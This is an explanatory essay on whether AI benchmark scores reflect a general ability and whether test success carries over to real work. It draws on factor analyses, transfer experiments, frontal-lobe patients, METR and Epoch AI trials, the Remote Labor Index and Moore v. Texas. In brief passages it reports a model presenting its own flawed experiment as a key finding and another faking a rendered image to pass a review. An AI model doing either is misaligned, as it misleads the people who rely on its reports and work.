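Four of the 12 benchmarks Zhu analyzed imitate paid work, and he wanted to know whether they measure something the others don't. A common rule keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce. The second factor's size was 0.91, below the 1.57 required, so by this rule there was only one factor. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For the work benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors did better than the average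 with linear methods, which add up weighted scores, but worse with decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall.

These results are compatible because a second factor has to be large to stand out from chance among 96 models, but a small one can still improve a prediction. The improvement doesn't show that paid work needs a separate ability, because the three factors predicted the other eight benchmarks better too. And since Zhu hid only one work benchmark at a time, the other three work benchmarks could help predict it.

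Epoch AI found a second component in its data that was barely large enough to distinguish from noise. Models that scored high on it did well at operating a computer and badly at video questions and the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI sees this as slight evidence that abilities are trained separately, which seems fair given how weak the result is. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

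Scores on different benchmarks can also correlate negatively. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that it took three factors to explain them. Two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with a test that penalises refusing harmless ones. Models that refuse more harmful requests are apparently also more likely to refuse harmless ones, such as a question about fireworks. However, these tests measure what models are inclined to do as well as what they can do, so the result is weak evidence against a common ability.

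### What release dates can do on their own

Factor analysis was designed for people, and AI models are an unusual population to apply it to. Many models are variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public website and removed most of them, largely because their names suggested that they were variants of others. Unlike people, models are also built to improve on their predecessors, by developers who know which benchmarks customers will look at. The tests change as well, because researchers drop a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right.

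The sequence alone can produce a positive manifold. Imagine a developer with five teams, each training one skill, where progress in one skill does nothing for the others. Every year's model is better at all five because every team has done another year's work. Suppose that release date accounts for 60% of the variation in each skill and that the rest is unrelated. The correlation between any two skills is then √0.6 × √0.6, or 0.6, and the first component accounts for

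(1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68%

of all the variation. This is a stronger general factor than psychologists find in people, although the models have no general ability at all. Among models released on the same day, the correlations would be zero.

The 60% is realistic, since Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on five benchmarks. Model size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

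Neither date nor size explains all of the agreement between tests. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Removing the effect of size lowered Kearns's average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's data, removing the effect of date cut the largest factor's share of what the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true change could be anything from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

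What remains could reflect a developer's wealth rather than a common ability. A rich developer can give all five teams more money, and its models will then beat others of the same age at everything. Zhu acknowledges that the subtraction can also remove too much. If a common ability exists and grows every year, removing the effect of date removes part of that ability.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. In a standard analysis, he found one factor with a 72% share. When he accounted for model size and used an S-shaped curve to relate ability to scores, he instead found three factors, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But he got nearly the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%) when he used the curve without accounting for size. The general factor therefore split because of the curve, and the result does little to show that the factor had only reflected model size.

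Krakauer's paper reports a fall in the general factor. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. The average correlation in the last group was 0.43. He links the fall to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, which are especially good at hard mathematics and science.

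The explanation is plausible, but four models are far too few to support it. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation between two unrelated tests in a sample of four is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the first component of four unrelated tests would explain about 60% of the variance on average. The newest models also scored close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, so the remaining differences between them are mostly noise. When Krakauer added each model in turn to all the earlier ones, the first component stayed above 90%. Much of the apparent fall may therefore be range restriction, in which correlations shrink because the models compared differ too little in their scores. The same effect occurs in research on hiring.

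### Predicting one benchmark from another

The correlation matters a good deal to someone who has seen only one score. Suppose a model is two standard deviations above average on one benchmark. The formula that predicts a person's second test score from the first gives these results for the correlations of 0.73 and 0.43:

| | Correlation of 0.73 | Correlation of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score on the second benchmark | 1.46 | 0.86 |
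| 95% interval | 0.12 to 2.80 | −0.91 to 2.63 |
| Chance of being below average | 2% | 17% |
| Chance of being two standard deviations above average again | 21% | 10% |

If the correlation is 0.73, the model will almost certainly be above average on the second benchmark, though perhaps only slightly. If it is 0.43, the model could be anywhere from the bottom fifth to the top 1%.

The higher figure applies to comparisons among models of all ages and sizes, where it is fairly easy to score above average. Someone choosing between the current leading models should expect a lower correlation. The 0.43 comes from only four models, so it just illustrates how low that correlation might be. Epoch AI warns that the correlations in its own benchmark data, where the median is also 0.73, tend to be higher for tests that cover a wider range of release dates.

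Scores also vary by fewer points among similar models. A low correlation among them therefore makes a prediction less useful for picking the best model, but doesn't mean that the prediction will be off by more points.

### Training one skill and testing the others

An experiment can distinguish between the two explanations, which correlations can't do. Researchers take one model, train it further on mathematics alone, and test it on a wide range of tasks before and after. Its size and developer stay the same. If there is a common ability and the training raises it, scores on the other tasks should rise too. If the skills are separate, only the mathematics scores should rise.

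Since 2025 many teams have trained models on one kind of task and tested them on others using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Several found broad gains. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an action. Training it only on typed commands raised its score for those by 14.2 points, for software projects by 11.5, for web search by 11.8 and for calls to other programs by 5.0. In *GlyphBench* (2026), training on games raised accuracy on separate reasoning problems from 56.0% to 63.5%, compared with 62.3% after training on mathematics and 59.0% after training on code.

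Other experiments found little or no transfer. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model on six social tasks, one at a time. The version trained on a marketplace game became very good at it, but its average performance on the other five tasks did not change. The version trained on a calendar task got much worse at bargaining and job interviews. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models given extra training only in mathematics and code improved by 11.1% in mathematics and 5.8% in code, but got 0.3% worse on tasks that depend on knowledge. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics raised puzzle scores from 9 to 24 but made coding worse.

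Gains can also transfer from one subject to another but not back. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small model gained about 20 points on a mathematics benchmark whichever of four subjects it trained on, while its scores for logic and puzzles hardly moved unless it trained on those. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar difference among six subjects. Mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other subjects, but logic, simulation and work with tables mostly did not. The paper suggests that the model's original training text already contained a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that training on almost any subject helped the model use what it had learned from that text.

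If so, some of these gains come from better elicitation of existing ability rather than greater ability. A model that learns from puzzles to check its work and finish with a clear answer will score higher in algebra without knowing more algebra. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games improved by 21.8% at algebra although they did poorly at the games, so the improvement is hard to explain as growing skill at games carrying over to algebra. The cross-subject gains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* were also much smaller on harder tests of mathematics and code, where good habits are presumably not enough.

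### The same training, opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested both on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The table shows some of the scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
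|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Science | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models moved in opposite directions on eight benchmarks, though some of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

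A single ability cannot go up and down at once, so these results are difficult for the common-ability explanation. Its defenders could say that the training raised the ability but damaged habits such as following instructions, or that Gemma improved too little at mathematics for any benefit to spread. But Qwen's mathematics clearly improved, and it still lost eight points on using tools. Strictly separate skills would have trouble with the table too, because practice at sums should not then affect planning by 12 points. (Qwen's huge gain on questions about a passage looks like elicitation. A base model that has had no training in conversation may understand the passage and still not give its answer in the expected form.)

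Cheng and colleagues think that the training mainly changes which strategies a model tends to use. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the model used three strategies before training and only one of them afterwards. On this account, practice in mathematics helps with another task if the strategies it encourages also work there, and hurts if it displaces the ones that task needs. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the attempts at that question before training, but the model may already have used that strategy too rarely for it to appear in 16 attempts.

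This resembles Thomson's theory that mental tests draw on overlapping sets of small processes. Because the sets overlap, success at one task is some evidence about others, but how much depends on the tasks. The overlap would also explain why *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which examined more than 20 models with high mathematics scores, found that gains carried over to other subjects in some models but not in others.

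### Giving every model the same preparation

In another kind of experiment, researchers train every model for a test before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers increasingly use what they know about benchmarks when they choose training data. This isn't cheating, since the model need not see the actual questions, but it distorts comparisons by giving some models more preparation than others. Preparing all of them for the test may be the fairest remedy.

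In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks. Before this training, two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better about 76% of the time. Afterwards they agreed about 88% of the time (in the paper's terms, Kendall's τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76), and one factor dominated the results.

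This is the best evidence for a general ability. If benchmark scores were correlated mainly because developers had prepared their models for all the benchmarks, equal preparation should have weakened the correlation, but it strengthened it. Unequal preparation seems to have hidden a common factor. That factor may be little more than model size and the amount of training text, but a larger model that learns almost any task better does have a general advantage.

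The same method provides evidence that separate training helps explain progress over time. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave old and new models equal preparation for MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, both followed the same relationship between scale and score. Newer models had apparently done better for their scale largely because they had more practice at that kind of question, so the common factor in these models seems to come mostly from scale. The finding may not hold for newer models that reason at length. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that, for reasoning tasks, the comparisons depend heavily on which training data the researchers choose.

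### What result would decide it

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether its scores correlate with those on other benchmarks. A low correlation would be strong evidence that models' abilities are trained separately. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. A high correlation would also be weaker evidence of one general ability than it seems, since larger and newer models might do better at the unusual task for several reasons.

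Transfer experiments, which train a model on one subject and test it on others, allow a sharper test. If there is one ability, training on different subjects may raise it by different amounts, but the gains in other subjects should stay in the same proportions. Suppose that training on mathematics raises coding by six points and law by three. Then science training that raises coding by four points should raise law by about two, as long as neither score is near its floor or ceiling. If skills are entirely separate, training on one subject should not raise scores in the others. If skills overlap, the proportions should depend on the training subject.

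The results so far best fit the view that models have many trained abilities that overlap. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on each of six subjects separately and found that the pattern of gains differed markedly by training subject. Training on a mixture of all six beat training on any single subject, even when the test was on that subject. This suggests that training on one subject can help a lot with others, provided that the mixture did not simply contain more problems.

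However, most of these experiments used small models, with between 4 and 35 billion parameters, and transfer might be broader in the largest ones. A developer could test this by giving several copies of a leading model the same extra training, except that each copy would skip a different subject. The developer would then give every copy the same brief practice in the test format, so that better elicitation would not be mistaken for greater ability, and test them all on new problems. If the copy that skipped law did nearly as well at law as the others, that would be strong evidence for a common ability. If it were no better at law than before the extra training, the separate-training explanation would be right about law, and a high score in mathematics would be a poor reason to trust the model with legal work.

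## Whether success in a test carries over to everyday life and work

After surgeons removed part of his frontal lobes, an accountant whom doctors called EVR still had an IQ of over 130. He also did well on tests of *executive function*, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and keep to a goal. But he could no longer do his job properly, and even fairly simple tasks took him hours.

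*The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) gives EVR as an early example of what some neuropsychologists call the *frontal lobe paradox*. Some people with damage to the front of the brain do well in tests and interviews and can describe a sensible course of action, but then fail to carry it out. EVR's scores were accurate, and so was the conclusion that he was intelligent, but it would have been a mistake to predict his performance at work from his performance in a clinic.

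### The Multiple Errands Test

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three patients whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of general ability, and two also did well on tests that were supposed to detect frontal damage. One patient, AP, was well above average in intelligence, memory and perception, but in daily life he was so often late and so disorganised that he never returned to work at his old level.

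The researchers gave each patient a list of errands in an unfamiliar shopping street, in what is now called the Multiple Errands Test. The patient had to buy a few things, such as a brown loaf, and be at a certain place 15 minutes after starting. He also had to find out several facts, such as the previous day's exchange rate for the French franc, and send them on a postcard. He was to spend as little as possible, enter a shop only to buy something, and use only things he had bought on the street, apart from a watch. Nobody gave him a pen, so he had to notice that he needed one.

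None of the errands was hard, and healthy people of similar age and IQ managed them fairly well. The patients did much worse. They went back to shops where they could have bought everything in one visit, broke the rules and forgot errands they had learned beforehand, and one left a shop without paying.

Shallice and Burgess also used an indoor test, in which patients had 15 minutes to do some of each of six simple tasks. Nobody told them when to switch, and they typically spent too long on one task. Since they had the same trouble at a desk once the examiner stopped directing them, crowds, traffic and shopkeepers cannot have been the only cause.

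### What the examiner supplies

In an ordinary test the examiner states the goal, lays out the materials, presents one task at a time and says when to stop. Even in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the patient has to discover a rule, the examiner gives her one card at a time and tells her at once whether she sorted it correctly. A patient who can't organise her own work may still do well because the examiner organises it for her.

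Shallice and Burgess thought their patients could form an intention, but that it did not come back to mind later unless something around them prompted it. Suppose a woman decides at breakfast to buy stamps on her way home. She buys them if a friend mentions stamps that afternoon. Otherwise she walks past the post office, even though she could have stated her plan at any time. The researchers considered and rejected two other explanations, poor motivation and forgotten instructions.

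This explanation fits AP better than EVR. Eslinger and Damasio, who published EVR's case in 1985, reported that he could spend hours choosing a restaurant by comparing menus and seating plans. He still remembered that he intended to eat out, so his problem seems to have been deciding where. The name "frontal lobe paradox" may therefore cover several deficits, and Newstead and colleagues complain that nobody has clarified which disorders it includes.

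### How often tests miss the problem

The literature on the paradox is small. Newstead and colleagues screened 20,537 search results and found only 28 relevant documents, including news articles and a briefing for members of parliament. Seven were case studies of patients, six of them from before 2000, and none used the paradox's name. Of the nine journal articles from this century, four were position articles, which argue for a view without presenting new data. Some position articles cited earlier ones as evidence, and most of the material for the general public came from one 2018 article by George and Gilbert.

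A handful of cases can prove that a person can pass the tests and still be unable to cope, but it can't show how common this is. Newstead and colleagues object to changing the law or assessment methods on so little evidence, though they do not dispute that standard tests miss some deficits. Their search probably understated the evidence, because it relied on a few names for the disorder and missed studies of the same question that use other terms, such as research on how well executive tests predict daily life.

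In *Improving the ecological validity of executive functioning assessment* (2006), Chaytor, Schmitter-Edgecombe and Burr compared neurological patients' test results with reports of how they managed day to day. Together, the tests accounted for 18% to 20% of the variation in those reports, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. If the scores follow a bell curve, a patient with an average test result has about an 8% chance of being among the 10% who cope worst, compared with 10% for an untested patient. An average result is therefore hardly any reassurance. The correlation may be weak partly because the reports are inconsistent, since relatives differ in what they notice and what they call a problem.

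The researchers could predict patients' daily functioning better when they also considered how demanding the patients' lives were and what aids they used, such as lists. This would be expected if patients' surroundings reduce how much planning they have to do. Two patients with the same deficit may cope very differently if one lives with an organised spouse and the other lives alone.

Making the test more like daily life also helps. Alderman, Burgess and colleagues (2003) gave a simplified version of the errands to 50 patients and 46 healthy people, and many patients who had passed the standard executive tests failed it. The test is laborious to run, because someone has to follow each patient round the shops and write down the errors. It also gives patients a list of goals, so those who pass may still be unable to decide for themselves what needs doing.

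### Capacity when words and actions differ

Suppose a social worker asks a man with a brain injury what he does before he leaves the house. He says he checks the cooker and explains clearly why that matters, but his sister has twice arrived to find a pan burning and nobody at home. An assessor who relied on the interview would conclude that he can decide for himself how much care he needs. George and Gilbert warned that assessments under the Mental Capacity Act could go wrong in this way and leave people without support or protection.

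The Mental Capacity Act does not mention executive function. *The frontal lobe paradox, executive dysfunction and the Mental Capacity Act*, Community Care Inform's guide for social workers in England, explains that executive dysfunction is most relevant to the part of the statutory test about using or weighing information. If the man cannot bring the danger to mind when he is putting on his coat, he can't use what he knows about it, even if he can recite it well while sitting in a chair. The courts have accepted that executive problems can affect understanding too.

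Community Care Inform advises assessors to probe fluent answers and look for evidence that the person can act on them. They may have to watch him making decisions at home and ask relatives and other professionals what they have seen. One lapse is weak evidence, so they may also need to show that he has repeatedly failed to recall the relevant information when he needed it. They should also consider whether support would enable him to decide, such as a notice on the front door, which might solve the problem with the cooker.

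A good interview is even less informative when a matter consists of many small decisions. *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* concerned a woman with diabetes and a personality disorder. In 2018 a judge of the Court of Protection, which decides such cases, found that her capacity to make decisions about her diabetes fluctuated. In 2019 another judge treated managing the disease as a single matter, because diet, blood tests, insulin and going to hospital when necessary all depend on one another, and found that she lacked capacity for it. Someone who weighs the information well in an interview is still in danger if she cannot do so during a later crisis.

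Evidence from behaviour can also lead assessors to deny capacity to people who only choose badly. Most people who say they will drink less don't manage it. In *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020), an expert thought that a man with alcohol-related brain damage lacked the capacity to decide where to live and what care to accept, because he overestimated his control over his drinking. Mr Justice Hayden disagreed and found that the man had capacity. The judge warned that the wish to protect vulnerable people must not override their right to make decisions they have the capacity to make.

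The words "use or weigh" are especially easy to misapply. In *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015), a woman had damaged her kidneys with an overdose and refused the dialysis that would probably have saved her. The hospital argued that she could not weigh her good chance of recovery. Mr Justice MacDonald found that she had weighed it and cared more about other things, such as avoiding a life she thought had lost its sparkle. If giving a fact little weight counted as being unable to weigh it, doctors could overrule any patient who disagreed with them about what matters.

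One way to tell inability from choice is to look at whether the person carries out his own plans. If a man misses appointments with his social worker but never misses a football match, he probably doesn't want to see her. If he also misses matches that he has bought tickets for and talked about all week, he probably can't act on his intentions. This evidence isn't conclusive, since friends remind him about a match and may not remind him about an appointment. But it is better evidence than whether an outsider approves of how he lives.

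### Epoch AI's tests on its own jobs

A benchmark for AI may supply much of the help that an examiner gives, so a model's score could exaggerate how well it would work without that help. Epoch AI tried to find out by giving models the work of its own staff, starting in February 2026 with one researcher's job. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he counts a task as completed only if he would want to use the result. An article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked acceptable on the surface, but he found so many problems with its style and accuracy that he would rather have started again.

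By October the trial had grown to six models and 11 tasks. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list five task areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

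People then marked the work against the requirements that an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, both 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The score also doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done, since the models may have met the easier requirements.

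The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. They made their worst errors on matters nobody had pointed out to them. Astra, running a small experiment on other models, limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read.

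Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models met the standard for a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were 17 points apart on the staff tasks, even though they roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

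| Model | Round | Capabilities index | Staff tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

(The index score for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.)

If the two rounds are comparable, Astra gained about five points on the index without getting any better at Epoch AI's work, while Fable gained eight and improved a great deal. The 17-point gap between them in November could be partly luck, because there are few tasks. If there were 11 again, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be 20/√11, or about six points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. If the standard deviation were 35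 points, the standard error would be almost 11, and chance would be a reasonable explanation.

Anyone at Epoch AI who used the index to choose between these two models would have had no reason to prefer either, although the staff tasks gave a fairly strong reason to prefer one of them.

No model met the standard on any task, but Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the testers drop each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The result therefore shows that some of the organisation's work is still beyond the models, but not how much.

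### METR's trials with software developers

In 2025, benchmark results proved a poor guide to practical benefit. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they knew well, having spent an average of five years on each. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI tools. Most used models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In METR's own tests, that model had completed about half of the software tasks that take people an hour.

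In a trial by METR, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39%. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. METR suggested that the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects and that the developers spent time checking and correcting the models' suggestions. The developers knew their projects unusually well and had less to gain from help than most, so the trial does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general.

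METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore left out some of the work where AI helps most. The slowdown found in 2025 is no guide to today's models, but developers in the first trial wrongly believed that AI had saved them time, which is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

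SWE-bench Verified automatically grades software repairs by running a set of tests on the repaired program. In 2026 METR also asked people who maintain some of these programs to review repairs by AI models. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. A repair can pass and still break something else, or leave code that the next developer can't follow.

### Complete paid projects

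The Remote Labor Index is a broader test of whether models can deliver finished work. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in 23 fields from architecture to audio production. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

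When the index came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates from the summer of 2026 of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

The models also had a great deal of support in achieving these results. Each worked on a computer with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second AI system played a demanding client, sending the work back for changes until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because models tend to overrate their own work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.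 Some of the rise since 2025 is therefore due to the support, but the results don't show how much.

A model that succeeds on 15.8% of projects may save a firm little time if the firm has to find out which ones succeeded. Suppose the firm lets the model try each project first, spends an hour checking the result, and has a professional redo the failures from scratch. A project that would take the professional 11.5 hours then takes an average of 1 + 0.842 × 11.5, or about 10.7 hours, a saving of 7%. If checking takes more than 1.8 hours, the firm loses time. It would save more if failed attempts were quicker to repair than to redo, or if it knew in advance which projects the model could do.

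In programming tests, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the projects it studied. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

The firm also cannot leave the checking to software. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older AI models. The automatic judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program. The automatic judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for tracking progress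 than for deciding whether to accept a piece of work.

### What a benchmark supplies

The analogy between patients and models concerns the test conditions. In both cases, the test can take care of part of the work that the patient or model would have to do in a job. The analogy does not assume that a model has anything like a damaged frontal lobe.

| Part of the work | Test in a clinic | Typical benchmark | Ordinary job |
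|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what needs doing | The examiner gives the task | The prompt states the task | The client may not know what to ask for |
| Finding the materials | They are on the table | The files and tools are in place | They are scattered, and some are missing |
| Choosing when to switch | The examiner presents one task at a time | The software presents one task at a time | Several tasks compete for attention |
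| Judging whether the work is good enough | The examiner marks it | A program marks it | The worker has to judge before handing it over |

An automatic grader can mark only answers that someone has specified in advance, so test designers tend to choose tasks with definite answers. These tasks rarely test whether a model can work out what the problem is.

Some recent benchmarks provide less of this help. In one from Artificial Analysis, the model has to use thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts to complete a project that would take people weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. The figure is low partly because a single missed requirement counts as a failure. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one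 95% of the time, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. But this strict rule can't explain why no model met even half of the requirements on about a third of the 91 tasks.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells AI training and testing, includes a problem much like the missing pen. A woman called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Home owners can avoid tax on up to $250,000 of profit if they have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. An AI system correctly answered that either date would qualify, but it did not mention that she would lose the tax break at around the end of August 2027. A good accountant would have told her the deadline without being asked, because she would need to know it if the sale fell through.

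It's not clear that the model failed for the same reason as the patients, who could say what they ought to do but didn't do it. A model that misses the deadline may not have learned the rule well enough, may have learned it but not apply it without a prompt, or may treat it as irrelevant. A tester could separate the first explanation from the second by giving a fresh copy of the model the same file and asking whether any deadline applies. If it answers correctly, it had learned the rule and needed a prompt. The same check would show whether Astra could have identified the flaw in its own experiment.

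Prompts may help models less with research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models hadn't seen. The models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and a clear measure of success, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement. They seem to have lacked good ideas, which an examiner doesn't supply.

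### Building the support around the model

The analogy between patients and AI systems fails most clearly in what happens after the test. If a patient does well only with an examiner beside him, his score is misleading because he won't have the examiner at home. A firm using an AI system can keep the support in place. It can write the instructions once, break the job into steps, have a second system check each step, and use the same arrangement on every job at any hour. The firm will then get the performance the model shows with that support, and a test without it would underrate the model.

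For patients, the difference between a test and everyday life is a matter of degree, because they can take some support home. In 2001, Barbara Wilson and colleagues published a trial with 143 people who had memory or planning problems, mostly after brain injuries. A pager reminded them when to do things such as take medicine or leave for an appointment. More than 80% of those who completed the trial were significantly more successful at these tasks with the pager than without it. But someone had to enter the reminders in advance, so a pager could not have helped AP foresee that he would need a pen.

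A firm's support has the same limit. The tax firm can add an instruction to list every deadline that might affect the client, and the model will probably stop missing deadlines like Anna's, but the firm can't write an instruction for an omission it hasn't thought of. A general critic, such as the one in the Remote Labor Index, covers more cases, but it might approve the worker's mistakes if both are built on the same model. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

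The support is therefore most dependable for work that comes up often enough that the firm has seen most of the ways it goes wrong. That includes Epoch AI's simple charts but not its research plans, which are different every time.

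## Whether great strengths can offset basic failures

An AI model that overlooks an obvious deadline may also be able to help prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the model has to know whether that ability makes up for such failures. A similar question has come up in American death-penalty cases, where the state responds to evidence of what a prisoner can't do by pointing to what he can.

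### Moore's lawns and pool games

Bobby James Moore shot and killed a shop worker during a robbery in 1980, when he was 20. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Moore v. Texas* (2017), at 13 he did not understand the days of the week and could hardly tell the time. He failed every subject in the ninth grade, dropped out and lived on the streets, where he kept eating from bins after getting food poisoning twice.

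After a 2014 hearing, a Texas judge found that Moore had an intellectual disability and recommended sparing him from execution. Clinicians divide adaptive functioning into conceptual, social and practical skills, and Moore was about two standard deviations below average in all three. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, rejected the finding. It reasoned that Moore's strengths made his limitations less significant, pointing out that he had survived on the streets, mowed lawns and played pool for money, and represented himself at trial.

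The Texas court also applied seven questions from its 2004 decision in *Ex parte Briseno*: whether people who knew the prisoner as a child thought he was disabled, whether he carries out plans, whether he leads or follows, whether he reacts rationally to events, whether he answers questions coherently, whether he can lie effectively, and whether his crime took planning. The court had cited no medical or legal source for them. According to The Arc, the court based them partly on Lennie, the farm worker in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*.

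### Why the Supreme Court objected

The Supreme Court overturned the Texas decision by five votes to three, and all eight justices rejected the Briseno factors. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the factors relied on popular stereotypes of disability. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may well hold a job, tell a lie or plan a theft. Texas used the factors only in death-penalty cases and not, for example, when it assessed schoolchildren.

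The majority also objected to how the Texas court had used Moore's strengths. A leading clinical manual states that significant limitations are "not outweighed by the potential strengths in some adaptive skills", and another requires a deficit in only one of the three areas. A man who is good company but can't manage his money or his medicine therefore has an adaptive deficit. The rule makes sense for clinicians because his social skills don't reduce the help he needs with his medicine. Clinicians are also wary of strengths that develop in prison, where staff organise most of daily life, much as an examiner organises a patient's test.

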